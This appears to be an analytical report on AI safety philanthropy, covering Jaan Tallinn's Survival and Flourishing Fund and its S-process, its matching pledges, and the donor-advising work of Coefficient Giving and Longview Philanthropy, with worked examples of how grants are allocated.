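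Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy recruited Tallinn. He helped to found Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, four years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, and he gives in his own name through programmes that Open Philanthropy doesn't run. His giving therefore doesn't show that the dominant funder attracted another donor. But it is still a good test of how much a second large donor helps, and Tallinn has gone unusually far in handing decisions to other people.

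### How the programmes fit together

The main programme is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds. Its main results tables for 2024 and 2025 list Tallinn as the source of every grant, so despite its name, it isn't a fund that many people have paid into. The rounds have grown from $2.01 million for one in late 2019 to $19.86 million for the main round in 2024, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Including the 2025 round, the totals come to about $146 million, a little of it from other funders.

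A full round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a group that has to pay salaries next month. SFF therefore lets "speculators", chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve early payments called speculation grants. Most groups get the money within a month of approval. SFF later subtracts this payment from the amount recommended in the full round, but a group keeps the whole speculation grant even if it exceeds the recommendation. In 2025, the Secure AI Project kept a speculation grant of $520,000 after receiving a recommendation of $383,000.

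Speculators also control entry to the full round, because an application needs a speculation grant to be sure of consideration. A recommender (the Survival and Flourishing Fund's name for an evaluator) can add an application without one but rarely does. The fund reassures applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only evaluated applications, so it doesn't show how many applications speculators turned away.

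Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme that ran alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) second round of 2023, with different recommenders. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million and SFF $9.16 million.

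Separate evaluators at Lightspeed and SFF recommended funding for FAR AI, a safety research group. Lightspeed's recommendation was for $472,577 and SFF's was for $404,000, but both sums came from Tallinn.

### The S-process, step by step

SFF uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Lightcone Commons, a newer pooled fund, has since reused. First, SFF and the funder draw up a list of possible recommenders, and SFF invites people from it. The panel changes each time, though three of the six recommenders SFF named in 2024 came back in 2025. Recommenders have to at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, and they choose which ones to study properly.

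Each recommender then gives the software a marginal value curve for each application. The curve shows how much good the recommender thinks the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received. It usually slopes downwards because applicants tend to fund their most important needs first. For example, a group's first $100,000 might keep its only engineer employed, while its fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office.

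The software uses the curves to simulate a set of grants. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the software allots a little money to the application that recommender values most at that point. The recommenders look at the result, vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and revise their curves. They repeat this until the last meeting ends, when their curves become final.

The funder also fills in curves, which show how much he would value letting each recommender direct another dollar. These curves determine how much money each recommender controls. Since 2024 SFF has included a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated panel member whose curves are the equally weighted average of the other members' curves.

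At the end of the process, the funder can adjust the amounts. A recommender who objects to a grant can publicly disown it, and SFF marks the grant with an asterisk. Two grantees in the 2025 table have asterisks.

In a field this small, evaluators often know the applicants or work for them. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both recommenders in 2025, when SFF recommended $1.607 million for MIRI. Their panel, the Main Track, recommended $46,000 of that, and a different panel recommended the other $1.561 million. One would expect this split if both men had recused themselves, but SFF's announcement of the results gives no rule on conflicts of interest. It also lists amounts by panel, not by person, so an outsider can't tell what each recommender supported.

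### An example with $1 million

Suppose a funder has $1 million and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Each directs $500,000, in steps of $100,000. Three groups have applied, and the table shows how much Ana and Ben value each group's first $100,000, its second, and so on up to its fifth.

| | Testing lab | Policy group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 |
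| Ben | 9, 7, 5, 3, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the testing lab, which she values at 10. Ben also likes the lab best, but Ana has now paid for its first $100,000 and he values the second at only 7. He gives instead to the policy group, which he values at 8. They carry on like this until the money runs out.

| Turn | Ana gives to | Ben gives to |
|---|---|---|
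| 1 | Lab (10) | Policy group (8) |
| 2 | Lab (8) | Policy group (6) |
| 3 | Course (7) | Lab (5) |
| 4 | Course (5) | Policy group (4) |
| 5 | Lab (4) | Policy group (3) |

The lab gets $400,000 and the course gets $200,000. The policy group also gets $400,000, even though Ana thinks it is worthless.

If the software had averaged their values and funded the best ten steps, the lab would have got $500,000, the course $300,000 and the policy group $200,000. SFF designed the S-process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns readers that the resulting list doesn't represent the panel's average opinion. This design can keep one funder's blind spots from shutting out good ideas, but it can also let one recommender's bad idea through.

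The example also shows how much power the funder keeps. Suppose he trusts Ana more and gives her $700,000 to direct, leaving Ben with $300,000. Ben runs out of money after three turns, Ana spends the rest, and the policy group again ends up with $200,000. It has lost half its grant even though neither recommender has changed their mind, and the funder hasn't had to express an opinion on it or even read its application.

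Recommenders also have some reason to understate how much they like a shared favourite, hoping that a colleague will fund it. The discussions probably limit this, since a recommender who praises the lab and then scores it at 2 would have to explain the low score.

### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Nine agreed to be named, up from six of the twelve in 2024. Six recommenders were on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to help people with little power. SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million, far more than its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, classified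 the 89 organisations by subject and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biology.

| Panel | SFF's estimate | Amount recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
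| Synthetic mean recommender | None given | $3.58 million | Not applicable |

The average recommender on the Freedom Track directed nearly eight times as much money as the average one on the Fairness Track. Three people, one of them anonymous, directed about 41% of the total. The most likely explanation is Tallinn's own curves, which determine how much each recommender can spend. The subject of freedom had little to do with it, since recommenders often crossed between tracks and applications that had asked only for the Freedom Track got just $1.11 million. If the curves are the cause, a count of twelve recommenders makes the round look more evenly spread than it was.

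SFF also published a list for other donors, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SFF reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and then $15 million, and the list shows which groups would have received the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $1.21 million of the extra $15 million. Donors can use the list to find good grants without hiring staff, but the amounts still depend on the same recommenders and on how much Tallinn trusts each of them.

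### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began making some of its recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only if the grantee raises money from others. It said it wanted to diversify funding, encourage other donors who wished to give more, and make its grantees more independent and their fundraising more robust.

Applicants could ask to receive some or all of their funding as matching pledges. They chose their own deadline and a rate of between 25 cents and $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. In return, the software boosted their evaluations to account for the outside money they would have to raise. SFF made 29 pledges worth up to $8.83 million, about a quarter of the round.

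Two of the matching grants from Jaan Tallinn's programmes went to the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Both organisations chose a matching rate of 1x, or one dollar for each dollar from outside donors.

| Grantee | Total recommended | Matching pledge | Deadline | Pledge as share of total |
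|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 | June 30, 2026 | 25% |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 | March 31, 2026 | 82% |

The AI Futures Project would have received about $1.5 million even if it had raised nothing elsewhere. Palisade took a much bigger risk, because apart from the pledge it had only its speculation grant of $205,000. The year before, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) had recommended $586,000 for Palisade with no matching condition. Tallinn's support for Palisade therefore appeared to nearly double in 2025, but it would have fallen by about two thirds if Palisade had found no other donors.

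The grantees would have had to raise about $15.4 million from others to claim all 29 pledges in full. Four groups that chose the lowest rate, 25 cents per outside dollar, account for $9.1 million of that. FAR AI, for example, needed almost $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000. At that rate Tallinn supplies only a fifth of the combined total, so these pledges would reduce a group's dependence on him the most, if the group can raise the rest.

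Every deadline had passed by the end of September 2026. SFF does not appear to have published how much was claimed by these two grantees or across the whole programme. Even a high figure wouldn't show that the pledges had brought in new donors, because an established group with a yearly fundraising campaign might have raised the same money anyway. SFF's announcement also refers only to "outside donations". If grants from Coefficient Giving qualify, a group that already has one could claim Tallinn's money without finding a new donor.

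SFF continued the pledges in 2026 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in all. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* divided this into $14 million to $28 million for the three existing tracks and $6 million to $12 million for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement. Tallinn funds all of them, but each new round has its own recommenders. SFF expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November. No totals appear to be public yet.

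### Many people decide, but one man pays

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) resembles the invented Harbour Institute, whose five committees all spent Ms Adler's money. The difference is that SFF names Tallinn on every line of its results, while the institute hid its donor. SFF also lists the charity that receives each payment, which helps because many small projects have no legal status and take donations through a host charity. Outsiders can see more here than they can with most private giving. Someone who reads only a grantee's website, however, may see the fund's name and assume it has many donors.

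The number of funders has also fallen. The second round of 2023 had two, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded. The institute gave about $1.5 million to four groups. Tallinn was the only funder in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025.

Tallinn doesn't have to follow the recommenders, either. In that 2023 round they recommended $223,000 for the MIT research group of Max Tegmark, another founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn had already awarded the group $1 million on his own, and that grant replaced the recommended one. SFF disclosed this, and it states that funders may make grants the S-process didn't endorse and may talk to recommenders as much as they like outside it. But it doesn't publish the size of the funder's final adjustments, so outsiders can't tell how much of the list he usually changes.

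Tallinn probably has good reason not to interfere much. The recommenders spend months on a round, and capable people would stop accepting invitations if he regularly ignored their recommendations. But they decide only because he delegates to them, and he could stop next year. SFF spreads control over grants much more widely than a donor with one adviser does, but less widely than twelve people giving their own money would.

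Spreading the decisions also has a drawback for grantees, because a new panel can have very different tastes. SFF's recommendation for MIRI rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.607 million in 2025, though most of the second figure was a matching pledge. Its recommendation for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, fell from $1.083 million to $565,000. Both changes could have happened without Tallinn changing his mind about either group. A grantee with one steady donor knows whom it has to please, but an SFF grantee's strongest supporter may leave the panel.

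### What a second donor adds

Even with these limits, Tallinn's money gives people another place to apply when Open Philanthropy's staff don't like an idea. In 2023, when some activists were starting to campaign for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, Lightspeed recommended $20,000 for PauseAI, a protest group, and $30,000 and $88,900 for two other projects that sought a moratorium. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have funded any of the three. The sums were under 1% of that round's total, but a new campaign with hardly any other money can do a lot with $20,000.

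MIRI is a larger example. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research even while funding about half of its budget. In 2025 SFF's recommenders favored giving MIRI $1.6 million.

SFF has also repeatedly recommended grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, and the amounts rose from $189,000 in late 2023 to $777,000 in 2025. Coefficient Giving has said that Good Ventures would not fund some conservative groups working on AI policy. That suggests why such groups would want another donor, though it doesn't show that the Foundation for American Innovation was turned down.

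A second donor can help even a group that never needs that donor's money, because the group's director has less reason to fear upsetting the largest funder. This benefit wouldn't show up in a list of grants, so the value of having both funders is probably greater than the few clear cases of SFF funding work that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund suggest.

The two funders often support the same groups. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.02 million for RAND's technology and security centre, and Good Ventures gave RAND $2.5 million. This agreement has some value because SFF's recommenders reached their own view, but it doesn't bring in any new ideas. SFF is also currently too small to replace the larger donor. Its whole 2025 round came to less than a third of the $108 million base grant that Coefficient Giving made to Resolution alone.

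Tallinn could afford to give far more. Anthropic's IPO raised the estimated value of his assets to €15.5 billion, according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026). SFF's 2026 budget is at most $40 million, less than 0.3% of that.

This wealth also raises a question about the programmes' independence from the AI companies. In 2025, SFF recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks how those companies handle safety, while Tallinn stood to gain if investors thought well of Anthropic. Having recommenders choose the grants gives some protection against this conflict. Tallinn's call for a moratorium on training new models is also some evidence that he doesn't put his investment first, since a moratorium would presumably hurt Anthropic's share price.

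A fall in AI shares could affect both Tallinn and Moskovitz at once. Anthropic makes up most of Tallinn's fortune, as the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev noted in *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that both donors were heavily invested in AI, and asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years.

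If Tallinn's whole fortune fell by that much, he would still have about €3 billion, roughly a hundred times what SFF expected to distribute in 2025. He could keep the programme at its current size if he wanted to and could sell enough shares. The larger loss for AI safety groups might be the extra money they had hoped he would give.

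## Advisers who recruit other wealthy donors

Tallinn built his own system for giving money away. Most rich people who start to worry about AI don't want to do that, and few of them could judge a proposal on, say, securing AI chips. They can hire staff, give to whichever group a friend mentions, or ask an adviser. A good adviser can find extra donors, which a cap or a matching pledge can't do alone.

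Coefficient Giving advises other wealthy donors alongside its work for Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy, a smaller organisation, also advises wealthy donors, and Coefficient Giving has welcomed it as an independent source of advice.

### How Coefficient Giving advises other donors

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's partnerships team was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Every quarter or year, the team lists possible grants that suit each donor's interests. It also helps donors evaluate opportunities and introduces them to pooled funds, including Longview's.

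Some of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends start as applications to Coefficient Giving itself. Open Philanthropy's 2024 *Request for proposals* on AI governance asked applicants to fill in a short form and let them give staff permission to share it with other funders. If staff liked a proposal, they could recommend it to Good Ventures or to other donors who might be interested, and each donor decided separately whether to fund it. Open Philanthropy told applicants that giving permission made them substantially more likely to get funding.

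Open Philanthropy said in a footnote that each of these donors gave far less to the field than it did. They typically wanted only a narrow subset of what it recommended and had other advisers too. As a group, they did not act on most of its recommendations, but it still expected them to give more than $50 million to the field in 2024.

These donors' $50 million could be a large or small share of AI safety philanthropy, depending on which of the organisation's own estimates one uses. The footnote put all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI at under $200 million a year, so these donors would have supplied over a quarter. A year later, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy had been in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which $50 million is 7% to 11%.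 The two estimates may define the field differently. The $50 million is everything the donors were expected to give, including grants they would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

Open Philanthropy had always meant to advise more donors, but it planned to meet Good Ventures' spending targets first. It sped up its plans to advise more donors in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas and, by default, stop expanding into new ones.

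The areas made up less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking, and the announcement didn't list them. People who worked in them said they included wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Alexander Berger gave an example of a new area that Good Ventures would not fund: his staff had hoped to explore whether AI systems could ever have moral claims of their own. Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

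Moskovitz said his energy, attention and political influence limited his grantmaking more than money did, and he didn't want to use them defending work he wasn't convinced by. He had once suggested endowing a separate organisation that would make the stranger grants and answer for them, but his colleagues persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. He pointed to a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and the grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city held him responsible.

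If Moskovitz is right about this, passing his money through another organisation does little to protect his reputation once people trace it, and only other people's money would protect it. This gave him a personal reason to want more donors. Berger's reason was more general. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, and thought new donors would make the field more stable both by adding money and by making the largest funder's role less exhausting. He started looking for someone to lead the partnerships team and asked donors interested in the moral status of AI to contact him.

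Some people had been trying to bring in donors for years and thought that Open Philanthropy had hindered them. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation ran Lightspeed Grants, said he had built it partly to attract funders other than Tallinn, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund its development and discouraged him from working on it. Moskovitz apologised for any discouragement. He said that when the FTX Foundation appeared, he felt the field was getting the variety of funders it needed, and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed.

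Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance team reported that in a single year the organisation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks. Some of that money went to groups that Good Ventures had dropped. One critic replied that outside donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so areas that Good Ventures avoided would still lose money overall. The team answered that donors had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, ready for right-of-centre AI policy, but that there were too few good proposals.

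Both could be right. Someone who hears that the largest funder has stopped funding an area may never start an organisation or write a proposal. To an adviser, this looks like a shortage of proposals.

On October 1, 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed course. It agreed to support work on the moral status of AI systems and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. This improved the funding prospects of the groups concerned, but it also gave them a reason to return to a donor they had been learning to manage without.

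### Matching a donor to a group's politics or region

Coefficient Giving thinks that policy groups do better with funders who share their politics or region, so for right-of-centre groups it matters who gives the money as well as how much they get.

Suppose a Republican senator's office receives a paper that recommends safety tests for large AI models. If known conservatives paid for the paper, the staff may read it as a concern from their own side. If Moskovitz paid for the same paper, they may see it as something his network wants and take it less seriously.

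Open Philanthropy's governance team said some grantees wanted money from people without its past or present ties to AI companies or particular groups. A conservative donor's name also does little for a conservative think tank if the grant comes from a pool with a dozen other donors. That would explain why Coefficient Giving said it usually advised AI donors on their separate giving rather than pooling their money, though it has since turned its own programmes into funds.

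The argument is plausible, but Coefficient Giving gave no example of a group that gained influence after changing its funders. The reaction to Politico's 2023 stories partly supports it, because a known link to one large donor gave critics something to attack. It's less clear that a different donor would fix this, since critics of a conservative AI safety group could attack its conservative funder instead.

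More European money has appeared. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders. The Astralis Foundation, which works from Britain and Sweden and has over a dozen donors, had raised more than $60 million for 2026 by August. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have prompted either effort, so they fit the argument for regional donors but do not show that advisers can recruit such donors.

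Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, whose results came out on September 30. The fund's list of grants shows $254,000 from Tallinn and $785,000 from Moskovitz for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank that Tallinn has often funded. A year earlier, Tallinn had supplied the think tank's entire $777,000.

The think tank got about a third more money from SFF than before, and three quarters of it came from Moskovitz, the field's dominant donor. By Coefficient Giving's argument, the think tank should have gone to a conservative donor, and neither man is known as a conservative. SFF's recommenders chose the grant, which gives some protection against Moskovitz's preferences, but the funding still shifted toward him.

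### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times as well

In its appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving says that when outside funders ask for advice, it can typically recommend grants that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding means the last and least valuable dollars that Good Ventures spends, so the recommended grants may not be more cost-effective than Good Ventures' average grant.

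A simple example shows where such an advantage could come from. Suppose every grant costs $1 million and an adviser scores each one by how much good it does. Good Ventures funds grants that score 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and then stops. Four more grants still need funding in an area that Good Ventures avoids.

| Outside donor | Score of the best grant still available | Multiple of Good Ventures' marginal grant |
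|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4.5 |
| Second | 7 | 3.5 |
| Third | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1.5 |

A dollar from the first donor does 4.5 times as much good as Good Ventures' last dollar. The donor needs no special skill to achieve this, because Good Ventures left a very good grant unfunded. The advantage shrinks with each new donor and disappears if Good Ventures enters the area and funds the best grants itself.

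Coefficient Giving published the claim one day after Good Ventures partially reversed its restrictions, but the appeal still cited conservative groups as an example of work that Good Ventures might not fund. The reversal may have been too small to matter. Berger didn't think it was a huge change, given how much Open Philanthropy was already doing with other donors. But the multiple should fall if Good Ventures keeps loosening its restrictions.

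Coefficient Giving gave four reasons for its number, some stronger than others. The restrictions on Good Ventures support it, as the example shows. So does some policy groups' need for other donors, including the implicit matches that come from limits on Good Ventures' share of their budgets.

Coefficient Giving also said that new donors could correct its blind spots. That is a good reason to want them, but an adviser can't recommend grants it has overlooked, so donors would have to find those grants on their own. Its remaining argument was that AI safety as a whole has too little money. A shortage makes every donor's next dollar more valuable, including Good Ventures', so it doesn't explain why an outsider's dollar would do several times more good than one of Good Ventures'.

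Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the range. Its staff scored both sides of the comparison, and they were trying to attract donors. But they know the available grants better than almost anyone, so the claim that outside donors have an advantage is believable, though the size of that advantage is a guess that outsiders can't check.

### Longview's services and growth

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018, and Simran Dhaliwal now runs it. It works on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The profile *Longview Philanthropy* describes a service that can include expert-led lessons, residential summits, a giving strategy, specific recommendations, background checks on grantees and a review of the results. Donors pay nothing for this. Manifund noted that Longview looks for clients who will give at least $1 million a year. Its private funds take gifts of over $100,000.

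Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, a 2025 job advert, describes two ways that donors give through Longview. Staff can recommend grants for the donor to fund, which lets the donor veto each one, or the donor can give to a Longview fund and leave the choice of grants entirely to the staff.

Longview is growing fast, though exact figures are uncertain. It first reported directing over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and later raised this to over $75 million. Both figures cover all its causes, so the amount for AI safety was smaller. On its hiring pages, Longview said it aimed to direct $200 million in 2026 and become the second largest funder in the field. Manifund used the $200 million as its estimate for the year, but found that Longview had taken the page down. Longview now said only that it expected 2026 to be "substantially bigger".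 An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had put the 2026 figure at $350 million.

Longview Philanthropy's staff has also grown, from 24 people in late 2025 to 37 in November 2026. In its June job posting *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview sought up to three more people to work on American AI policy, which it called one of its main priorities.

Good Ventures may remain just as dominant even if Longview reaches $200 million. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving publicly listed about $409 million in AI-related grants for 2025, and it was allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Longview's $75 million was about 18% of the 2025 figure, and its $200 million target is 20% of the 2026 figure. The categories don't match exactly, but Longview seems to be growing at about the same rate as the largest funder.

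Totals for money "directed" can also overstate an adviser's influence, because they can include money that a donor would have given to the same group anyway, and grants that another funder counts as its own.

### One public fund closes while a private one grows

Longview now wants donors who can give a lot. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, launched in August 2022, was set up so that anyone could support work on extreme risks from new technology, but its Frontier AI Fund, which began in December 2024, is for large donors.

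| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Frontier AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give | Anyone | Donors of over $100,000 |
| Number of donors | Over 2,000 | Not public |
| Money | Over $3.5 million granted in four years | $20 million raised and $11.1 million granted in nine months |
| Reports on grants | Public | Private, for large donors |
| Status in late 2026 | Closing | Open |

Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. The fund stopped taking new donations, with a final grant round for money that arrived by September 30, 2026, and Longview promised a last report on the grants before the end of the year. The public fund granted about $1,750 per donor, so one gift at the private fund's minimum equals the amount granted for about 57 donors.

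Closing the public fund is a sensible business decision for Longview, since the private fund granted three times as much in nine months as the public one had in four years. But only the public fund brought in thousands of donors and published what it did with their money. Closing it removes far more donors from the field than the partnerships team's twenty or so clients add, even if the public fund's donors gave little in total. Longview has directed them to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it admits it hasn't evaluated in depth.

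Longview Philanthropy now publishes less about the private fund. One version of the fund's web page, *Frontier AI Fund*, gives the sums in the table and says that the money went to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The version in use in November 2026 mentions the 18 organisations but not the money. Neither version names the organisations. Anyone considering a gift of over $100,000 can ask for the full report.

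### Who pays for Longview

Longview advises donors for free, and much of the money to pay its staff has come through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's records list ten grants or groups of grants to Longview, totaling about $22.25 million.

| Funder and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, operating costs, October 2024 | $15,961,273 |
| Open Philanthropy, operating costs, four earlier grants | $4,020,258 |
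| Open Philanthropy, AI policy development at the OECD | $770,076 |
| Open Philanthropy, sharing information on effective giving | $595,426 |
| Open Philanthropy, nuclear security grantmaking | $500,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, five smaller entries | $404,557 |
| Tallinn, general support, SFF's 2024 round | $522,000 |

About $20 million of Open Philanthropy's total was for operating costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* describes the four earlier grants, and Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) puts the large one at $15,162,840. The higher figure in the list is probably a later revision. The records don't name the original donor, but it was probably Good Ventures.

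Tallinn's $522,000 is much smaller by comparison. Longview's other supporters include Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller, Rafael Albert, and private donors and foundations that it doesn't identify. These supporters fund its operations and may or may not also take its advice. Longview doesn't publish a list of clients.

Outsiders would need Longview's budget to calculate exactly how much it depends on Open Philanthropy, but can estimate it roughly. If each of Longview's 24 staff in late 2025 cost $300,000 a year, including offices and events, it would have needed about $7 million a year. The October 2024 grant alone would have covered around two years.

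Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant donor, has probably provided much of the funding for Longview, whose work includes finding alternative donors. This makes sense because Berger wanted more donors, and new donors rarely want to pay for advice before they know it's good, so someone else had to fund it. But the funding also gives Longview a reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient Giving's staff.

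There is some evidence that Longview makes decisions independently of its largest funder, Good Ventures. In 2025 it launched a private fund for research on whether AI systems could be conscious, an area that Good Ventures had refused to fund the year before.

The two advisers agree on other grants. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an appeal from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that both Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated the group and were recommending it to their donors. Forethought sought funding until June 2027, either $3.9 million to expand or $2.4 million to continue as it was. Longview's American arm also gave money in 2024 to Horizon, which Open Philanthropy already favoured, according to *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a profile on the grant-tracking site Impala. This overlap doesn't prove that one adviser copied the other, since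 both may have chosen the same groups independently for the same good reasons.

Longview is also vulnerable if Good Ventures loses interest. Its donors could keep giving their own money, but they might lose the free advice, and some would probably give less without it.

### Twenty donors and one adviser

Suppose an adviser reads 100 proposals, of which 30 deserve funding. It recommends 20, but only 15 of these are among the deserving 30. Twenty donors each pay for the four grants they like best from the list. On paper, the field now has twenty funders who made their own choices with their own money. But the 15 good proposals that the adviser missed get nothing, and they would still get nothing if two hundred donors chose from the same list.

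The main worry about advised giving is that more donors share the cost while the same few advisers may still choose what gets funded. It also affects what an outsider can infer from a donor's name. A Senate aide who learns that a conservative philanthropist backs a think tank will assume that a conservative looked at it and approved. If the philanthropist just paid for the top item on a list from Moskovitz's adviser, the donation is much weaker evidence of conservative approval than the aide thinks.

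Coefficient Giving says the outside donors it advises make their own decisions, and the evidence for this is quite good. Good Ventures almost always follows its recommendations, but in 2024 the outside donors didn't act on most of the ones they received.

Still, many of these donors want to fund only one kind of work, so they often refuse a grant because it is outside their area, and the refusal is little evidence of whether the adviser judged the grant well. Open Philanthropy's governance team described Good Ventures as among the most flexible of the AI funders it advised. Staff also know from years of practice what Good Ventures will approve. As staff get to know their newer clients, those donors will probably approve more of the grants they recommend, without having become any less independent.

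More importantly, a veto protects only against funding bad grants. In the example, sceptical donors might reject all five bad grants on the list, but they can't use a veto to add the 15 good ones that never reached it.

They need a second source of ideas for that, and Open Philanthropy said that its other donors typically had one. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises donors too, besides Longview. Manifund also listed Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that may advise people giving more than $1 million. If a second adviser read the same 100 proposals and had an independent 50% chance of finding each good one, it would find seven or eight of the 15 that the first adviser missed. If it had learned the job from the same people and shared most of their assumptions, it might find two.

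A donor with several advisers gets more than one judgement, though probably fewer than the number of advisers suggests. Coefficient Giving sends clients to Longview's funds, Longview has relied largely on Open Philanthropy's grants, and both recommend Forethought. But Longview entered a field that Good Ventures had declined, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund was funding technical research before Coefficient Giving's staff caught up.

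Advised donors also become more independent over time, which donors to a pooled fund may not. Someone who has read forty recommendations and turned down thirty has learned a lot about the field and could hire their own staff next year. Twenty such donors would protect the field against Good Ventures leaving much better than one more Good Ventures grant would, even if they all take the same advice for now.

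### The case for and against private reports

Neither adviser publishes a full list of its clients, and Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. Longview says private reporting lets those funds support work that is riskier, more ambitious or confidential. For example, a group talking to officials about a security flaw in AI chips might not want its plans in a public report. Private reporting also means a new project can fail without embarrassing anyone.

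Donors benefit as well. People known for large gifts get flooded with requests, and political donors may also make enemies. Moskovitz has said his political work left him anxious about retribution. Someone considering a first gift of $200,000 to AI safety might reasonably decide against it to avoid the publicity.

Outsiders can see very little of the money that Longview claims to direct. By Impala's count, its American arm made about five grants in 2024, worth nearly $455,000. Judging by Longview's own figures, it directed roughly $30 million that year, so American filings would show less than 2% of the total. Its British arm may have made other grants, but donors presumably paid for most of the rest directly or through their own foundations and donor-advised funds, where the public record would not mention Longview.

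Grantees also can't know whether they have stayed within their own limits on any one donor's share of their funding unless Longview tells them who gave to the Frontier AI Fund. If somebody later finds an undisclosed link to Moskovitz, the secrecy will look like a deliberate attempt to hide it, even if Longview kept the donors' names private for ordinary reasons.

Secrecy also undermines the argument for matching donors to groups. A right-of-centre think tank benefits politically from a right-of-centre funder only if people can find out who the funder is. An anonymous conservative donor provides money, but a Senate aide who looks up the think tank's funders still sees only Moskovitz's name. Advisers who let donors choose whether to be named should probably tell them that anonymity removes the political benefit.

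Most of the conflict is avoidable. Longview could publish the private fund's grantees and amounts a year late, leave out the few that need to stay confidential, and state the largest donor's share of the fund without naming the donor. That would let a grantee calculate how much it depends on any one person without exposing donors who want to stay private. SFF has named its donors, grantees and amounts for years and has had no trouble finding groups that want the money.

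## Pooled funds and shared grant rounds

A pooled fund takes money from several donors and has one team decide on the grants. Each donor gives up the veto they would keep if they used an adviser, and in return doesn't have to read any proposals. The grantee fills in one application and usually thanks the fund on its own website without naming the donors.

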